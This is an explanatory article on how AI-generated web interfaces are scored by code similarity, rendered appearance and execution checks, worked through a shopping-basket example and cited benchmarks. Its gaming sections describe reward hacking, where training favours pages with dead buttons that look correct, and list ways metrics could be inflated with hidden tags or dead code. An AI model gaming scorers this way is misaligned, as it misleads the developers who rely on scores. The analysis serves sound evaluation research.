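# Judging generated interfaces by rendered appearance versus source similarity

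## What is being scored, and what each scorer can see

Interface generation is the task of having an AI model write the code of a web page or application from a written request, a screenshot or a design file. Human judges are slow and expensive, so benchmark builders mostly use software to judge the result. Four methods are common. Source similarity measures how closely the generated code matches a reference program, compared as text or as a tree. Visual fidelity measures how closely the page, as drawn by a browser, matches a picture of the reference page, which is the original page or design the model had to reproduce. A screenshot judge is a multimodal model (one that reads images as well as text) that scores the page from pictures of it. An execution check builds the page, loads it, operates it and compares what happens with what should happen.

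These scores determine leaderboard rankings, and developers also use them as rewards in training, so what they leave out matters. Working code and code that does nothing when a user clicks can produce the same picture in a browser.

The task is about a decade old. *pix2code* (Beltramelli, 2017) trained a neural network on synthetic screenshots, 1,500 for each of three platforms, paired with code in a small layout language. The network ignored the wording of labels, and Beltramelli scored its output token by token against the reference code. *Design2Code* (Si, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used 484 real web pages and compared screenshots instead of code. Most new benchmarks in 2025 and 2026 involve using the page. *WebCraftBench* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 from those two years, including itself, and in 14 of them a script, a model or a person uses the application before it is scored.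 One of the 14, *WebRISE* (2026), checks the state changes that a request calls for.

### A shop basket

A simple example is a shopping basket page with one product, a quantity box, a total, a Remove button and a field for a note to the shop. Its code mixes three languages. HTML lists the elements on the page. CSS, inside the `style` block, sets how they look. JavaScript, inside the `script` block, is a programming language the browser runs to make the page respond to the user.

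```html
<style>
  #basket { width: 320px; padding: 16px; border: 1px solid }
  #basket > * { display: block }
</style>
<div id="basket">
  <p>Blue mug, 8.00 each</p>
  <input id="qty" type="number" min="1" value="2">
  <p>Total: <span id="total">16.00</span></p>
  <button id="remove">Remove</button>
  <input id="note" placeholder="Note to the shop">
  <p id="shown"></p>
</div>
<script>
  const get = id => document.getElementById(id);
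  function draw() {
    const n = Number(localStorage.qty ?? 2);
    get("basket").hidden = n === 0;
    get("qty").value = n;
    get("total").textContent = (8 * n).toFixed(2);
    get("shown").textContent = localStorage.note ?? "";
  }
  get("qty").onchange = e => {
    localStorage.qty = Math.max(1, Math.floor(e.target.value)); draw(); };
  get("remove").onclick = () => { localStorage.qty = 0; draw(); };
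  get("note").onchange = e => { localStorage.note = e.target.value; draw(); };
  draw();
</script>
```

The `draw` function reads the saved quantity and note and writes them onto the page. `localStorage` is a small store that the browser keeps for each site on the user's machine, so this basket survives a reload. A real shop would keep the basket on a server.

### From the request to the stored data

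A screenshot of this basket shows a 2 and a total of 16.00, but not what should happen when the 2 becomes a 3. *UI2App* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a search box, which may start searching when the user presses Enter, clicks a button or types. All three designs fit the same picture. Written requests leave gaps too. Liu and colleagues collected 369 requests from real users and classed 63.4% as less than fully specified. Many different programs can therefore correctly answer one request, so any scorer that requires a page to match a single reference will sometimes reject correct work.

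The model's answer is source code, and source similarity scores only that code, including parts that no user will ever reach. Liu and colleagues describe an entry page with a broken button. Everything behind the button is unusable, but a scorer that reads the code can still give credit for it. *RefCraft* (2026), a benchmark of pages built from visual references, loads every page in a browser because generated HTML varies so much in structure that nobody can reliably work out its look and behaviour from the text.

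When a browser opens the file, it parses the HTML into the Document Object Model, or DOM, a tree of page elements that scripts can read and change. Mozilla's *Populating the page* describes this process, in which the browser also builds a separate tree of style rules from the CSS. The finished DOM does not record whether an element came from the HTML or from a script. A saved copy of the tree also doesn't normally list functions that a script has attached to a button, as the basket's script does with `onclick`. Liu and colleagues strip script and style blocks from their DOM snapshots to recognise repeated pages, so a basket whose Remove button works and one whose button does nothing produce the same tree.

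The browser then renders, or draws, the page. It combines the two trees, leaves out scripts and any element whose style is `display: none`, works out the size and position of each box for the current window, and paints the pixels. Picture comparison and screenshot judges start from this rendered appearance, which is specific to one window size and one moment. If an image with no declared dimensions loads late, the browser has to lay the page out again, so two screenshots of the same code taken a second apart can differ. A screenshot from a phone-sized window may also look different.

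A screenshot doesn't show what a click will do, so an execution check has to operate the page. It can use a fixed script or a browsing agent, which is a model that clicks, types and scrolls in a real browser. *RefCraft* runs scripts that scroll, hover, click and type, and captures a screenshot of each resulting state along with measurements from the browser. *I-WebGenBench* (2026) doesn't use screenshots at this step. Its probe operates the interactive elements and checks whether the DOM changes, which catches a button that does nothing but would not by itself catch one that changes the wrong thing. Timing can also mislead a tester. In an example from Mozilla, a page's scripts kept the browser busy for more than a second and a half, and the browser ignored every click during that time although it had already drawn the page.

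Stored data is the hardest thing to judge from a screenshot. It is part of an application's state, which is whatever the application currently holds, on or off screen, such as basket contents, saved records and permissions. A lost basket quantity may show up only after a reload, on another page or in the shop's own records. According to *State-Aware Generation of Deployable Websites from Visual Prototypes and Requirements* (2026), the evaluator of the Vision2Web benchmark starts each functional test from the state the previous test left behind, so the score also reflects saving and server behaviour. The same evaluator scores visual appearance separately. Screenshots can also look the same whether or not a task has been done. *Interactive Reward Agent* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent had to stop the Chrome browser from opening an unwanted site at launch. Chrome's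 main settings page looked the same before and after, and the evidence was in the preference files.

### Four variants of the basket

Variant A looks and behaves the same, but its source is different. Its HTML contains one empty element, and a script builds the rest.

```html
<style>
  main { width: 320px; padding: 16px; border: 1px solid }
  main > * { display: block }
</style>
<main></main>
<script>
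  const box = document.querySelector("main"), store = localStorage;
  const add = (tag, props) =>
    box.appendChild(Object.assign(document.createElement(tag), props));
  add("p", { textContent: "Blue mug, 8.00 each" });
  const count = add("input", { type: "number", min: 1 });
  const sum = add("p");
  const drop = add("button", { textContent: "Remove" });
  const memo = add("input", { placeholder: "Note to the shop" });
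  const echo = add("p");
  const paint = () => {
    const n = Number(store.qty ?? 2);
    box.hidden = n === 0;
    count.value = n;
    sum.textContent = "Total: " + (8 * n).toFixed(2);
    echo.textContent = store.note ?? "";
  };
  count.addEventListener("change", () => {
    store.qty = Math.max(1, Math.floor(count.value)); paint(); });
  drop.addEventListener("click", () => { store.qty = 0; paint(); });
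  memo.addEventListener("change", () => { store.note = memo.value; paint(); });
  paint();
</script>
```

Variant B is the reference with one character missing.

```css
#basket { width: 32px; padding: 16px; border: 1px solid }
```

The basket shrinks to a tenth of its width, so the text runs down the page roughly one word to a line and the input boxes stick out over the border. Everything still works, though parts of it may be hard to find. Si and colleagues abandoned text comparison because there are many ways to write the same page and because a small change in code can produce a large change on screen.

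Variant C is the reference without these two lines.

```js
get("total").textContent = (8 * n).toFixed(2);
get("remove").onclick = () => { localStorage.qty = 0; draw(); };
```

The page looks perfect on first load because the HTML already contains the figure 16.00. The total then stays at 16.00 whatever the quantity, and the Remove button does nothing. Chen and colleagues observed a similar problem with real models. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview the same screenshots of a shop, pressed "Add to Cart" twice in each result and opened the cart. Gemini's shop was the more faithful copy, but only Claude's cart updated. *A Survey of Image-to-Code Generation for Software Engineering* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites pages that scored 0.71 to 0.79 on CLIP, a measure of image similarity, while only 20% to 52% of their interactions succeeded.

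Variant D changes one property name.

```js
get("shown").innerHTML = localStorage.note ?? "";
```

The browser treats the note as plain text with `textContent` but parses it as HTML with `innerHTML`. A customer who types "Please gift-wrap" will notice no difference. Mozilla's *Element*, the documentation of this property, warns that `innerHTML` makes cross-site scripting possible, an attack that runs the attacker's code in another person's browser. The browser won't run a `script` element inserted this way, but it will run code attached to other elements, such as an image with a broken address and code to run on error. In the small basket above, the attacker could reach only their own browser, but in a shop that shows customers' notes to its staff, the code would run in the staff's browsers.

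A false pass is a faulty result that a scorer accepts, and a false fail is a sound result that a scorer rejects. If each scorer works as designed and demands a close match, the four variants should come out like this:

| Scorer | A: rewritten source | B: broken layout | C: dead button, fixed total | D: unsafe note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source similarity | false fail | false pass | false pass | false pass |
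| Picture comparison or screenshot judge, first load only | correct pass | correct fail | false pass | false pass |
| Execution check of quantity, total, Remove and an ordinary note | correct pass | false pass | correct fail | false pass |

All three miss the fault in variant D. An execution check would find it only if someone typed a hostile note. C and D both have hidden faults, meaning defects that do not appear in the screenshots a scorer receives, but ordinary use reveals C's within seconds.

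### Counting a scorer's mistakes

Researchers test how far to trust a scorer by comparing its judgments with people's judgments of the same work. Shi and colleagues had a model judge whether an agent had completed each of 100 desktop tasks, and human reviewers judged the same runs. The model inspected files and settings as well as the screen.

| | People: success | People: failure |
|---|---|---|
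| Evaluator: success | 23 | 0 (false passes) |
| Evaluator: failure | 6 (false fails) | 71 |

Precision is the share of runs the evaluator passed that deserved to pass, here 23 of 23 (100%). Recall is the share of deserving runs that it passed, here 23 of 29 (79%). Both figures change if the aim is to find failures. Recall is then 100%, since the evaluator rejected all 71 failures, and precision is 92%, since 71 of its 77 rejections were right.

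The agreement rate is simply the share of cases with matching verdicts, 94% here. It flatters a scorer when one verdict is common. A program that rejected every run unseen would have agreed with the reviewers 71% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The reviewers accepted 29% of the runs and the evaluator accepted 23%. Two raters deciding at random at those rates would both accept 0.29 × 0.23 of the runs and both reject 0.71 × 0.77, so they would agree on 61.3% by chance. With an observed agreement of 0.94, kappa is (0.94 − 0.613) / (1 − 0.613), or 0.84. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and a program that rejects every run would score 0.

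Agreement and kappa can differ widely. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models as judges on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers with expert preferences. The judge with the highest kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with the experts 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which probably explains only part of it. Chance agreement would have to be about 69% to explain the whole gap, which is hard to reconcile with their description of the labels as balanced. Their agreement rate also excludes pairs that the experts called a tie, so the two figures may not cover the same pairs.

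Kappa can mislead when one verdict is very rare. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, reports a kappa of 0.85 for Gemini 3 Flash as a judge of one kind of violation and −0.01 for a much rarer kind, even though raw agreement was high. People and the evaluator both marked all 15 Chrome tasks in Shi and colleagues' sample as failures, which makes the kappa formula divide by zero. The four counts in the table are safer to use than any single figure calculated from them.

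The human verdicts can show who was right about a page, but not what caused the error. Liu and colleagues point out that when a browsing agent reports that a Remove button does not work, the button may be broken, or the agent may have failed to find it or press it properly.

### Gaming

All these statistics describe how a scorer performs on work that nobody has tailored to it. Gaming a scorer means raising the score without improving what it should measure. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, compare this to a student who copies another's homework to get the mark, which meets the literal requirement but teaches the student nothing.

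A developer who knows that a benchmark takes one screenshot at first load could deliberately game it by instructing a model to focus entirely on the first screen. An optimiser, meaning any process that keeps whatever scores higher, can produce the same pages without anyone intending it. If developers reward a model for visual fidelity alone, the reference basket and variant C, with its dead button and fixed total, receive exactly the same reward. The two lines that make the basket work add nothing to the reward, so training does not encourage the model to write them. In their survey of 150 systems, Zhang and colleagues call this kind of gaming in training, usually known as reward hacking, the central obstacle to training image-to-code models by trial and reward.

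## Comparing the source code with a reference

Source similarity is the only one of the four methods that needs neither a browser nor a judge. The score, usually between 0 and 1, takes little computation and is the same every time. Researchers have used some form of it since *pix2code*.

### Edit distance

The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. To make a similarity score of it, *Analyzing the Instability of Large Language Models in Automated Bug Injection* (2025) divides by the length of the longer text:

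similarity = 1 − distance / max(length₁, length₂)

*UIBenchKit* (Le, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for comparing interface generators, divides the distance by the sum of the two lengths, which gives higher scores. With the ordinary distance, two texts of equal length and nothing in common would score 0.5, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

The reference basket is about 940 characters long. Variant B, which has the broken layout, is missing one of those characters and scores 0.999. Variant A, which looks and works the same as the reference, is about 1,070 characters long. Turning the reference into A takes at least 130 insertions, so A cannot score above 0.88. Its actual score is much lower because almost every line is different. Variant D, which has the security hole, scores at least 0.98.

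### BLEU

BLEU comes from machine translation, where it dates from 2002. It splits both texts into tokens (words, numbers, punctuation marks) and counts how many short runs of tokens they share. A run of *n* tokens is an n-gram. In the form that *StatLLM* (2025) sets out, with the usual maximum of four tokens and equal weights, the score is:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here pₙ is the share of the generated code's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Each n-gram counts at most as many times as it appears in the reference, so repeating a matching line doesn't raise the score. BP is the brevity penalty, which prevents a very short output from scoring well by including only fragments that are likely to match. It is 1 if the generated code is longer than the reference, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where *r* is the length of the reference and *c* is the length of the generated code.

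The basket's style block is short enough to score by hand, and it is where variant A stays closest to the reference. The block has 23 tokens, counting each name, value and punctuation mark as one. Variant A has `main` instead of `#basket` once in each of the two rules, and variant B has `32px` instead of `320px`.

| Length of run | Runs in the block | Matched by A | Matched by B |
|---|---|---|---|
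| 1 token | 23 | 21 | 22 |
| 2 tokens | 22 | 19 | 20 |
| 3 tokens | 21 | 17 | 18 |
| 4 tokens | 20 | 15 | 16 |

The lengths are equal, so the brevity penalty is 1. Variant A scores (21/23 × 19/22 × 17/21 × 15/20)^(1/4), or 0.83, and variant B scores 0.88. The gap widens over the whole file, because A's HTML is a single empty element, while the rest of B is identical to the reference and brings its score to about 0.99.

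Real pages score far lower. In *MLLM-Based UI2Code Automation Guided by UI Layout Information*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested their system LayoutCoder against nine baselines. On 250 Design2Code pages, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a round of self-revision produced pages that looked much like the originals (82.7 out of 100 on CLIP) but shared almost no runs of code with them (2.7 on BLEU).

LayoutCoder reached a BLEU of 26.1 on 250 of the world's most visited sites, compared with 1.95 for Claude, and this dataset accounts for most of LayoutCoder's average lead of 10 points. Output length probably explains part of the gap. The models could write at most 4,096 tokens at a time, and the median page in the set has 1,118 tags. BLEU's brevity penalty multiplies the score of an output a quarter as long as its reference by e^(−3), or about 0.05. The token limit constrains LayoutCoder less because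 it generates a page block by block and joins the blocks.

### CodeBLEU and htmlBLEU

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, argued that BLEU ignores what makes code different from prose, namely keywords, tree structure and exact meaning. Their score is a weighted sum of four parts:

CodeBLEU = α × BLEU + β × weighted BLEU + γ × tree match + δ × data-flow match

The weighted BLEU compares single tokens and gives a language's keywords five times the weight of other tokens. The tree match parses both programs into syntax trees, removes the names, and calculates the share of the reference's subtrees that also appear in the generated code. The data-flow match does the same for the links between variables that show where each value comes from. Ren and colleagues first set the four components' weights to 0.25 each and later recommended 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4.

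One of the paper's examples shows why the metric also compares data flow. A function that should return the mean of an array returns the wrong variable. It still scores 95 out of 100 on BLEU and 100 on tree match, and only the data flow differs.

Ten programmers rated outputs from 1 to 5 on three tasks: writing Java from a description, translating Java to C#, and repairing Java bugs. CodeBLEU's correlation with their ratings was 0.97 to 0.98, compared with 0.92 to 0.97 for BLEU. Each task had only three or four systems to correlate, so these figures are weaker evidence than they appear. *Out of the BLEU* (2022) adds that Ren and colleagues compared CodeBLEU with only two other automatic measures, BLEU and exact match.

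The repair task is more informative for interfaces. The weakest system scored 90 on BLEU and 81 on CodeBLEU, but it produced the exact fix only 3% of the time, and the programmers rated it 1.4 out of 5. A buggy function is already nearly identical to its repaired version, so almost any output scores well. *Previously on... Automating Code Review* (2025) reports the same problem in another researcher's work, where median CodeBLEU stayed above 80% because code with a small change, right or wrong, remains close to the reference. Variants B, C and D are all small changes of this kind.

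CodeBLEU does not transfer directly to web pages, because HTML has no data flow. Soselia, Saifullah and Zhou (2023) proposed htmlBLEU as a replacement in *Learning UI-to-Code Reverse Generator Using Visual Critic Without Rendering*. They objected that BLEU penalises every difference equally, including differences that nobody can see on the page, and they wanted to avoid the computation that rendering requires. htmlBLEU combines ordinary BLEU, a BLEU weighted towards important HTML keywords, and measures of how well the two DOM trees and the attributes of corresponding elements match.

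Their headline evidence is a rank correlation of 0.764 between htmlBLEU and the pixel error of the rendered page, against 0.329 for BLEU. (More similarity should go with less error, so these are presumably sizes without their minus signs.) That compares one automatic measure with another. Soselia and colleagues also asked 59 volunteers to look at original and generated screenshots side by side and to rate structure and colour from 0 to 100, but they did not report how htmlBLEU correlates with those ratings. The averages for two of their models give some idea:

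| | Model without the visual critic | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| htmlBLEU | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| People's rating of structure | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| People's rating of colour | 0.66 | 0.51 |

The model whose structure people liked less does better on both code scores, though the scores match people's preferences on colour. The test pages were synthetic, each with at most six shapes and a word of text, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

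### Tree measures

Comparing trees avoids some of the fuss over names and spacing. Gui, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *WebCode2M*, a dataset of 2.56 million real pages with their screenshots, introduced TreeBLEU. It breaks each DOM tree into its smallest pieces, an element together with its direct children, and ignores text and attributes:

TreeBLEU = pieces found in both trees / pieces in the reference tree

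Despite its name, the score measures recall, or how much of the reference appears in the generated page. It has no brevity penalty and does not penalize extra material. *WebCode2M* and *JanusCoder* (2025) define it in words as the opposite ratio, with the generated page's pieces in the denominator, so a reader comparing numbers has to check which ratio the code computes.

After a browser adds the standard wrapper, the reference basket has five pieces, each a parent element with its children: `html` with `head` and `body`, `head` with `style`, `body` with `div` and `script`, the `div` with its six children, and a `p` with its `span`. Variant B has all five and scores 1. Variant A uses a `main` as its container and has no `span` in its total, so it has only the first two pieces and scores 0.4. A page containing only a style block also scores 0.4.

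On the shortest of Gui and colleagues' test pages, GPT-4o scored 0.85 for visual similarity and 0.15 on TreeBLEU. WebCoder, a much smaller model they trained on their own dataset, scored 0.78 and 0.35. *JanusCoder* reports a similar pattern, with its 7- and 8-billion-parameter models ahead of every proprietary model on TreeBLEU and slightly behind the best on appearance. It treats the tree score as a sign of usable, extensible code. Another possible explanation, at least for WebCoder, is that its training pages came from the same web crawl as the test set, so it learned how those sites tend to nest their elements, which TreeBLEU rewards whether or not the nesting is good.

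### Who still uses these scores, and why

Papers still commonly compare generated code with a reference, usually alongside visual scores. Wu and colleagues say they use BLEU because previous work did, and they define the task as producing code that resembles the original in nesting and tags. *EfficientUICoder* (2025) also reports BLEU. It rejects the newer CodeBERT, a neural network that turns code into vectors for comparison, because CodeBERT was trained on six languages that do not include HTML or CSS and reads at most 512 tokens, while a generated page often has thousands.

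*PSD2Code* (Chen and Chen, 2025) uses both CodeBLEU and CodeBERT. The system turns Photoshop files into React, a JavaScript framework, so the code has data flow for CodeBLEU to compare, and CodeBERT was trained on at least one of the languages, though the length limit still applies. Chen and Chen want code that fits a company's engineering conventions, and their dataset supplies a reference implementation for each design. Le and colleagues include edit distance alongside visual scores to cover "structural code similarity". That label overstates what edit distance measures, since it compares characters without regard to element boundaries.

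*WebUIBench* (2025) has a better reason for comparing HTML strings. It does so only in tasks where a model has to correct or edit existing code, on the grounds that clear instructions leave one right answer. Correct code that is written differently, like variant A, is then less of a concern, but the near-miss problem gets worse. If the task were to repair variant B, a model that returned the file unchanged would score 0.999 on edit distance. Exact match suits such tasks better, and in Ren and colleagues' repair experiment it agreed more closely with the programmers' ratings than either BLEU or CodeBLEU did.

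### Raising the score without improving the page

Researchers observed that common boilerplate makes unrelated programs look alike, so they built CrystalBLEU. It deletes the most frequent n-grams before computing BLEU, according to *Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?* (2026). *David vs. Goliath* (2025), which compares models that write driving scenarios, removes the 500 most frequent n-grams and notes that CrystalBLEU separates equivalent programs from different ones better than BLEU or CodeBLEU does. Web pages are full of such n-grams, including closing tags and stock style rules, so a model could get credit for a page's skeleton regardless of its content.

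The other routes are deductions from the formulas rather than documented incidents. htmlBLEU rewards matching attributes, so using class names common in reference sites should raise it even if no style rule uses them. *FullFront* (2025), a benchmark of front-end work, bases a quarter of its code score on the length of the longest sequence of tags that appears in the same order in both files, divided by the length of the reference's tag sequence. Extra tags don't lower that part of the score or TreeBLEU, so adding hidden lists, tables and forms to a page could raise both but not reduce them.

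Code that never runs can earn credit too. If a model places the basket's `onclick` line inside a function that nothing calls, the Remove button doesn't work, but the line's n-grams match the reference as well as before. Dead code earns this credit only if it resembles the reference. *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (2025) inserted arbitrary dead code into programs and found that this lowered their CodeBLEU similarity. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) found the same, and found that replacing a `for` loop with an equivalent `while` loop also lowered similarity. Neither change affects the program's behaviour.

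A model being tested does not see the reference code, which limits how closely it can imitate that code unless it remembers the page. Zhang and colleagues warn that any real page may be in a model's training data. Wu and colleagues checked for this by adding 100 newly registered sites, and Claude's BLEU score was slightly higher on those than on the famous sites (2.45 against 1.95). That is some evidence against memorisation, though the famous pages are also much longer. Imitation is a greater risk when developers use text similarity as a training reward, because a model can learn the reference set's coding patterns over many attempts.

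### Reading the code without matching it

The source contains information that a screenshot lacks. At a browser's default settings, `width: 320px` and `width: 20rem` draw the same basket. If a user with poor eyesight sets a larger default text size, only the second basket grows with it. But if the reference uses `320px`, comparing source code would give this more adaptable version a lower score. A scorer can instead check the code for the desired property without a reference program.

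Two years after TreeBLEU, its first author took this approach. Gui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Figma2Code*, gave ten models 213 designs from Figma, a design tool, each with a picture and a data file listing every element. Like Si and colleagues, they dropped reference code because one design has many valid implementations. Visual fidelity is scored against the design picture, and four percentages describe the code:

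- **Relative units:** the share of layout properties that use units such as `%` or `rem`, which adapt to the screen or the text size.
- **Absolute positioning:** how often elements sit at fixed coordinates outside the normal flow of the page. Lower is better.
- **Semantic tags:** the share of elements whose tag states their role, such as `header` or `article`, where a `div` states nothing.
- **Arbitrary values:** the share of class names with a one-off value written in, such as `w-[123px]`, where a team would normally use a shared setting. Lower is better.

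| Model | Visual similarity | Relative units | Absolute positioning | Semantic tags | Arbitrary values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.84 | 1.7% | 14.4% | 15.4% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.81 | 4.4% | 10.5% | 29.0% | 25.5% |
| Grok 4 | 0.80 | 2.3% | 31.1% | 13.9% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.74 | 3.7% | 2.9% | 25.2% | 2.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.62 | 4.7% | 1.4% | 35.8% | 0.9% |

The models that copied the design best tended to write more rigid code. Zhang and colleagues overstate this in their survey when they call the most faithful model's code the least maintainable. GPT-5 was the most faithful, but Grok 4 did worse on both maintainability measures. Gemini 2.5 Pro came second for fidelity but used more semantic tags than GPT-4o.

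A test on a single model gives better evidence of the cause. Given only the picture, ERNIE 4.5 scored 0.57 for visual similarity and used almost no absolute positioning (0.01%). When it also had the data file, its similarity rose to 0.69 and its absolute positioning to 2.8%. An agent that started from a rule-based conversion of the file and revised it reached 0.80 similarity and 13.6% absolute positioning. Gui and colleagues conclude that models partly copy coordinates directly from the file. A purely rule-based converter had the lowest pixel error of any method they tested, with 58% absolute positioning and no relative units.

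*ComUICoder* (2026) reports TreeBLEU against a reference, but it also compares the parts of a generated page with one another and counts the lines taken up by near-duplicates. A product card pasted in twenty times looks the same as one reusable card used twenty times, but a developer who wants to change the pasted card has to edit it in twenty places.

Inspecting properties gives different results for the basket variants than matching does. Variant A's `main` element, which lowered its BLEU and TreeBLEU scores, gives it a higher share of semantic tags than the reference. Variants B, C and D get the same four percentages as the reference, because a wrong width, a dead button and an unsafe note don't affect any of them. The percentages are also easy to game. Changing every `div` to `section` would raise the semantic share without making the page easier to maintain.

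## Comparing the rendered picture with a reference

Variant B, the squeezed basket, gets a nearly perfect source similarity score, although anyone who opens the page can see the fault. A visual fidelity score compares screenshots, so differences in the code affect it only if they change how the page looks.

The comparison is fair only if both pictures are taken under the same conditions. *WebAnything* (2026), which compared copies of live websites with the originals, used a window of 1440 by 1000 pixels and fresh anonymous sessions, switched off animations and waited 15 seconds after loading. Even so, only three of the 12 chosen page states yielded a usable pair of pictures, and the copy of the Coursera home page showed an older version than the live site.

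### Pixel error and SSIM

The simplest measure is the average difference between corresponding pixels, with red, green and blue each running from 0 to 255. *WebAnything* turns this mean absolute error into a similarity score:

pixel similarity = 1 − mean absolute error / 255

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-as-a-Tool*, square the differences before averaging, which gives large errors more weight.

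SSIM, the structural similarity index, dates from 2004. It compares the pictures through a small sliding window, 7 by 7 pixels in *WebAnything*'s case. For each window it takes the mean brightness μ and the variance σ² of both pictures, x and y, and their covariance σₓᵧ, which is high when light and dark fall in the same places:

SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂))

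C₁ and C₂ are small constants, usually 6.5 and 58.5, that prevent division by zero. The page's score is the average over all windows, and identical pictures score 1.

Suppose black text covers 4% of a white page. The table shows how three changes affect the pixel similarity of the whole page and the SSIM of one window that is 20% covered by letters.

| Change | Pixel similarity, whole page | SSIM, one window of text |
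|---|---|---|
| All text deleted | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Text moved so that no letter overlaps its old position | 0.92 | −0.25 |
| White background turned light grey (230 out of 255) | 0.91 | 0.99 |

Pixel error ranks the page with no text as closest to the reference and the page with the grey tint as furthest from it. SSIM barely penalizes the tint, but it also scores misplaced text below missing text. On either measure, a model that can't place a paragraph exactly would score higher by leaving it out.

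Misplacement is common, because one wrong gap near the top pushes everything below it out of line. *WebCoder* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows two attempts at the same page. One scored 0.920 on pixel comparison. The other scored 0.659 because it had wider gaps between sections and a phone picture in the wrong proportions, which stretched the page by about 18%. A multimodal judge gave both full marks for their text. Yang and colleagues reduce this problem with an extra measure that traces the outlines in the rendered and reference pictures and accepts matches slightly off position.

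Matching empty space also raises SSIM, since two identical blank windows score 1. *Does It Render Everywhere?* (Guo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) scored pages from eight generators. The generators' average SSIM ranged only from 0.78 to 0.81, while their scores for reproducing the right blocks of text ranged from 0.33 to 0.77.

### LPIPS and CLIP

LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) runs both pictures through an image-recognition network and compares the network's internal responses at each position in several layers. It weights the differences and averages them into a distance, where 0 means identical. Its developers fitted the weights to people's judgments of which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original. LPIPS is less sensitive to tiny shifts than pixel error is, because the deeper layers respond to larger areas. But it averages over the whole picture, so one wrong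 digit in the basket's total would hardly change the score.

CLIP is a network that learned to match pictures with captions. It converts a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the similarity of two pictures is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings **a** and **b**:

CLIP similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

Before computing their CLIP score, Si and colleagues paint over all the text with colours from its surroundings, so the score cannot reflect wording. They then squash the screenshot into a square, which loses small details. The version of CLIP they use takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, so on a page 4,000 pixels tall, an icon 14 pixels high shrinks to less than one pixel.

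The scores also bunch together. These are some of Si and colleagues' results out of 100, where block match measures how much of the text a page reproduces:

| Model and method | Block match | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct prompt | 93.0 | 90.4 |
| WebSight VLM-8B | 55.9 | 87.6 |
| LLaVA 1.6-7B, direct prompt | 50.4 | 84.6 |
| Idefics2-8B, after revising its own page | 12.3 | 78.4 |

Idefics2-8B's output omitted nearly all the text, yet its CLIP score was within 0.12 of GPT-4o's. At the high end, Gui and colleagues used a CLIP similarity of 0.95 as the threshold for removing near-duplicates from their collection of designs. Most of the useful variation therefore lies between about 0.78 and 0.95, so a gap of 0.02 or 0.03 can be substantial.

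One remedy is to use a different network. Gui and colleagues use DINOv2, which learned from pictures without captions, because it does better than an open version of CLIP on most image-level and pixel-level tests. Their ten models' scores on it range from 0.60 to 0.84. Yang and colleagues also use DINOv2, but cut each screenshot into overlapping tiles of 448 by 448 pixels and compare the tiles at full resolution, which preserves small details. A growing number of benchmarks instead replace the embedding with a multimodal judge.

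Pixel and embedding scores can rank methods differently. Gui and colleagues' rule-based converter had a lower pixel error than their agent (0.12 against 0.19), but the agent had a higher DINOv2 embedding similarity (0.80 against 0.62). They include pixel error because an earlier study found that it closely tracks people's preferences, but here at least one of the two measures must be misleading.

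### Matching blocks of text

Whole-picture scores don't show what went wrong, so Si and colleagues added four measures that compare individual blocks of text. To find the blocks, their program gives each piece of text in the HTML its own colour, takes two extra screenshots and tracks the coloured pixels. They tried open-source text recognition first, but its output was too noisy.

The program then pairs the blocks of the two pages so that the total similarity of their wording is as high as possible. It rejects any pair below 0.5, and it can merge neighbouring blocks if that improves the match. The four scores follow from the pairs:

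- **Block match** = total area of matched blocks / total area of all blocks, counting both pages
- **Text** = 2 × characters in common / total characters in the two blocks
- **Position** = 1 − max(|Δx|, |Δy|), where Δx and Δy are the distances between the blocks' centres as fractions of the page's width and height
- **Colour** = similarity of the text colours under CIEDE2000, a formula that allows for how people perceive colour differences

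The last three are averages over matched pairs.

Suppose a reference page has blocks with areas of 100, 60 and 40. The generated page reproduces the first two exactly, omits the third and adds a block with an area of 30. The matched area, counted on both pages, is 100 + 100 + 60 + 60 = 320, and the unmatched area is 40 + 30 = 70. Block match is 320/390, or 0.82.

These scores are a better guide to what is missing than CLIP, but they also have weaknesses. If a page shows "Total: 18.00" where the reference has "Total: 16.00", the pair still scores 0.92 for text. A button labelled "Delete" shares too few letters with "Remove" to count as a match, so the program records one missing block and one invented block. The position penalty depends on page length, so a block 100 pixels too low loses 0.1 on a page 1,000 pixels tall but only 0.02 on one of 5,000. The scores exclude pictures, icons and backgrounds,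 which only CLIP assesses. Variant B would get full marks for text and colour because its words and their colours are correct, and only position and CLIP would be likely to reveal the squeezed layout.

### How well these scores predicted people's choices

Si and colleagues tested their measures on 100 pages with models from 2023 and 2024. Raters saw an original page and two generated versions, and chose the version closer to the original. One version always came from the baseline, Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision, and the other came from one of ten combinations of model and prompt. Five raters judged each pair, and the majority choice was used.

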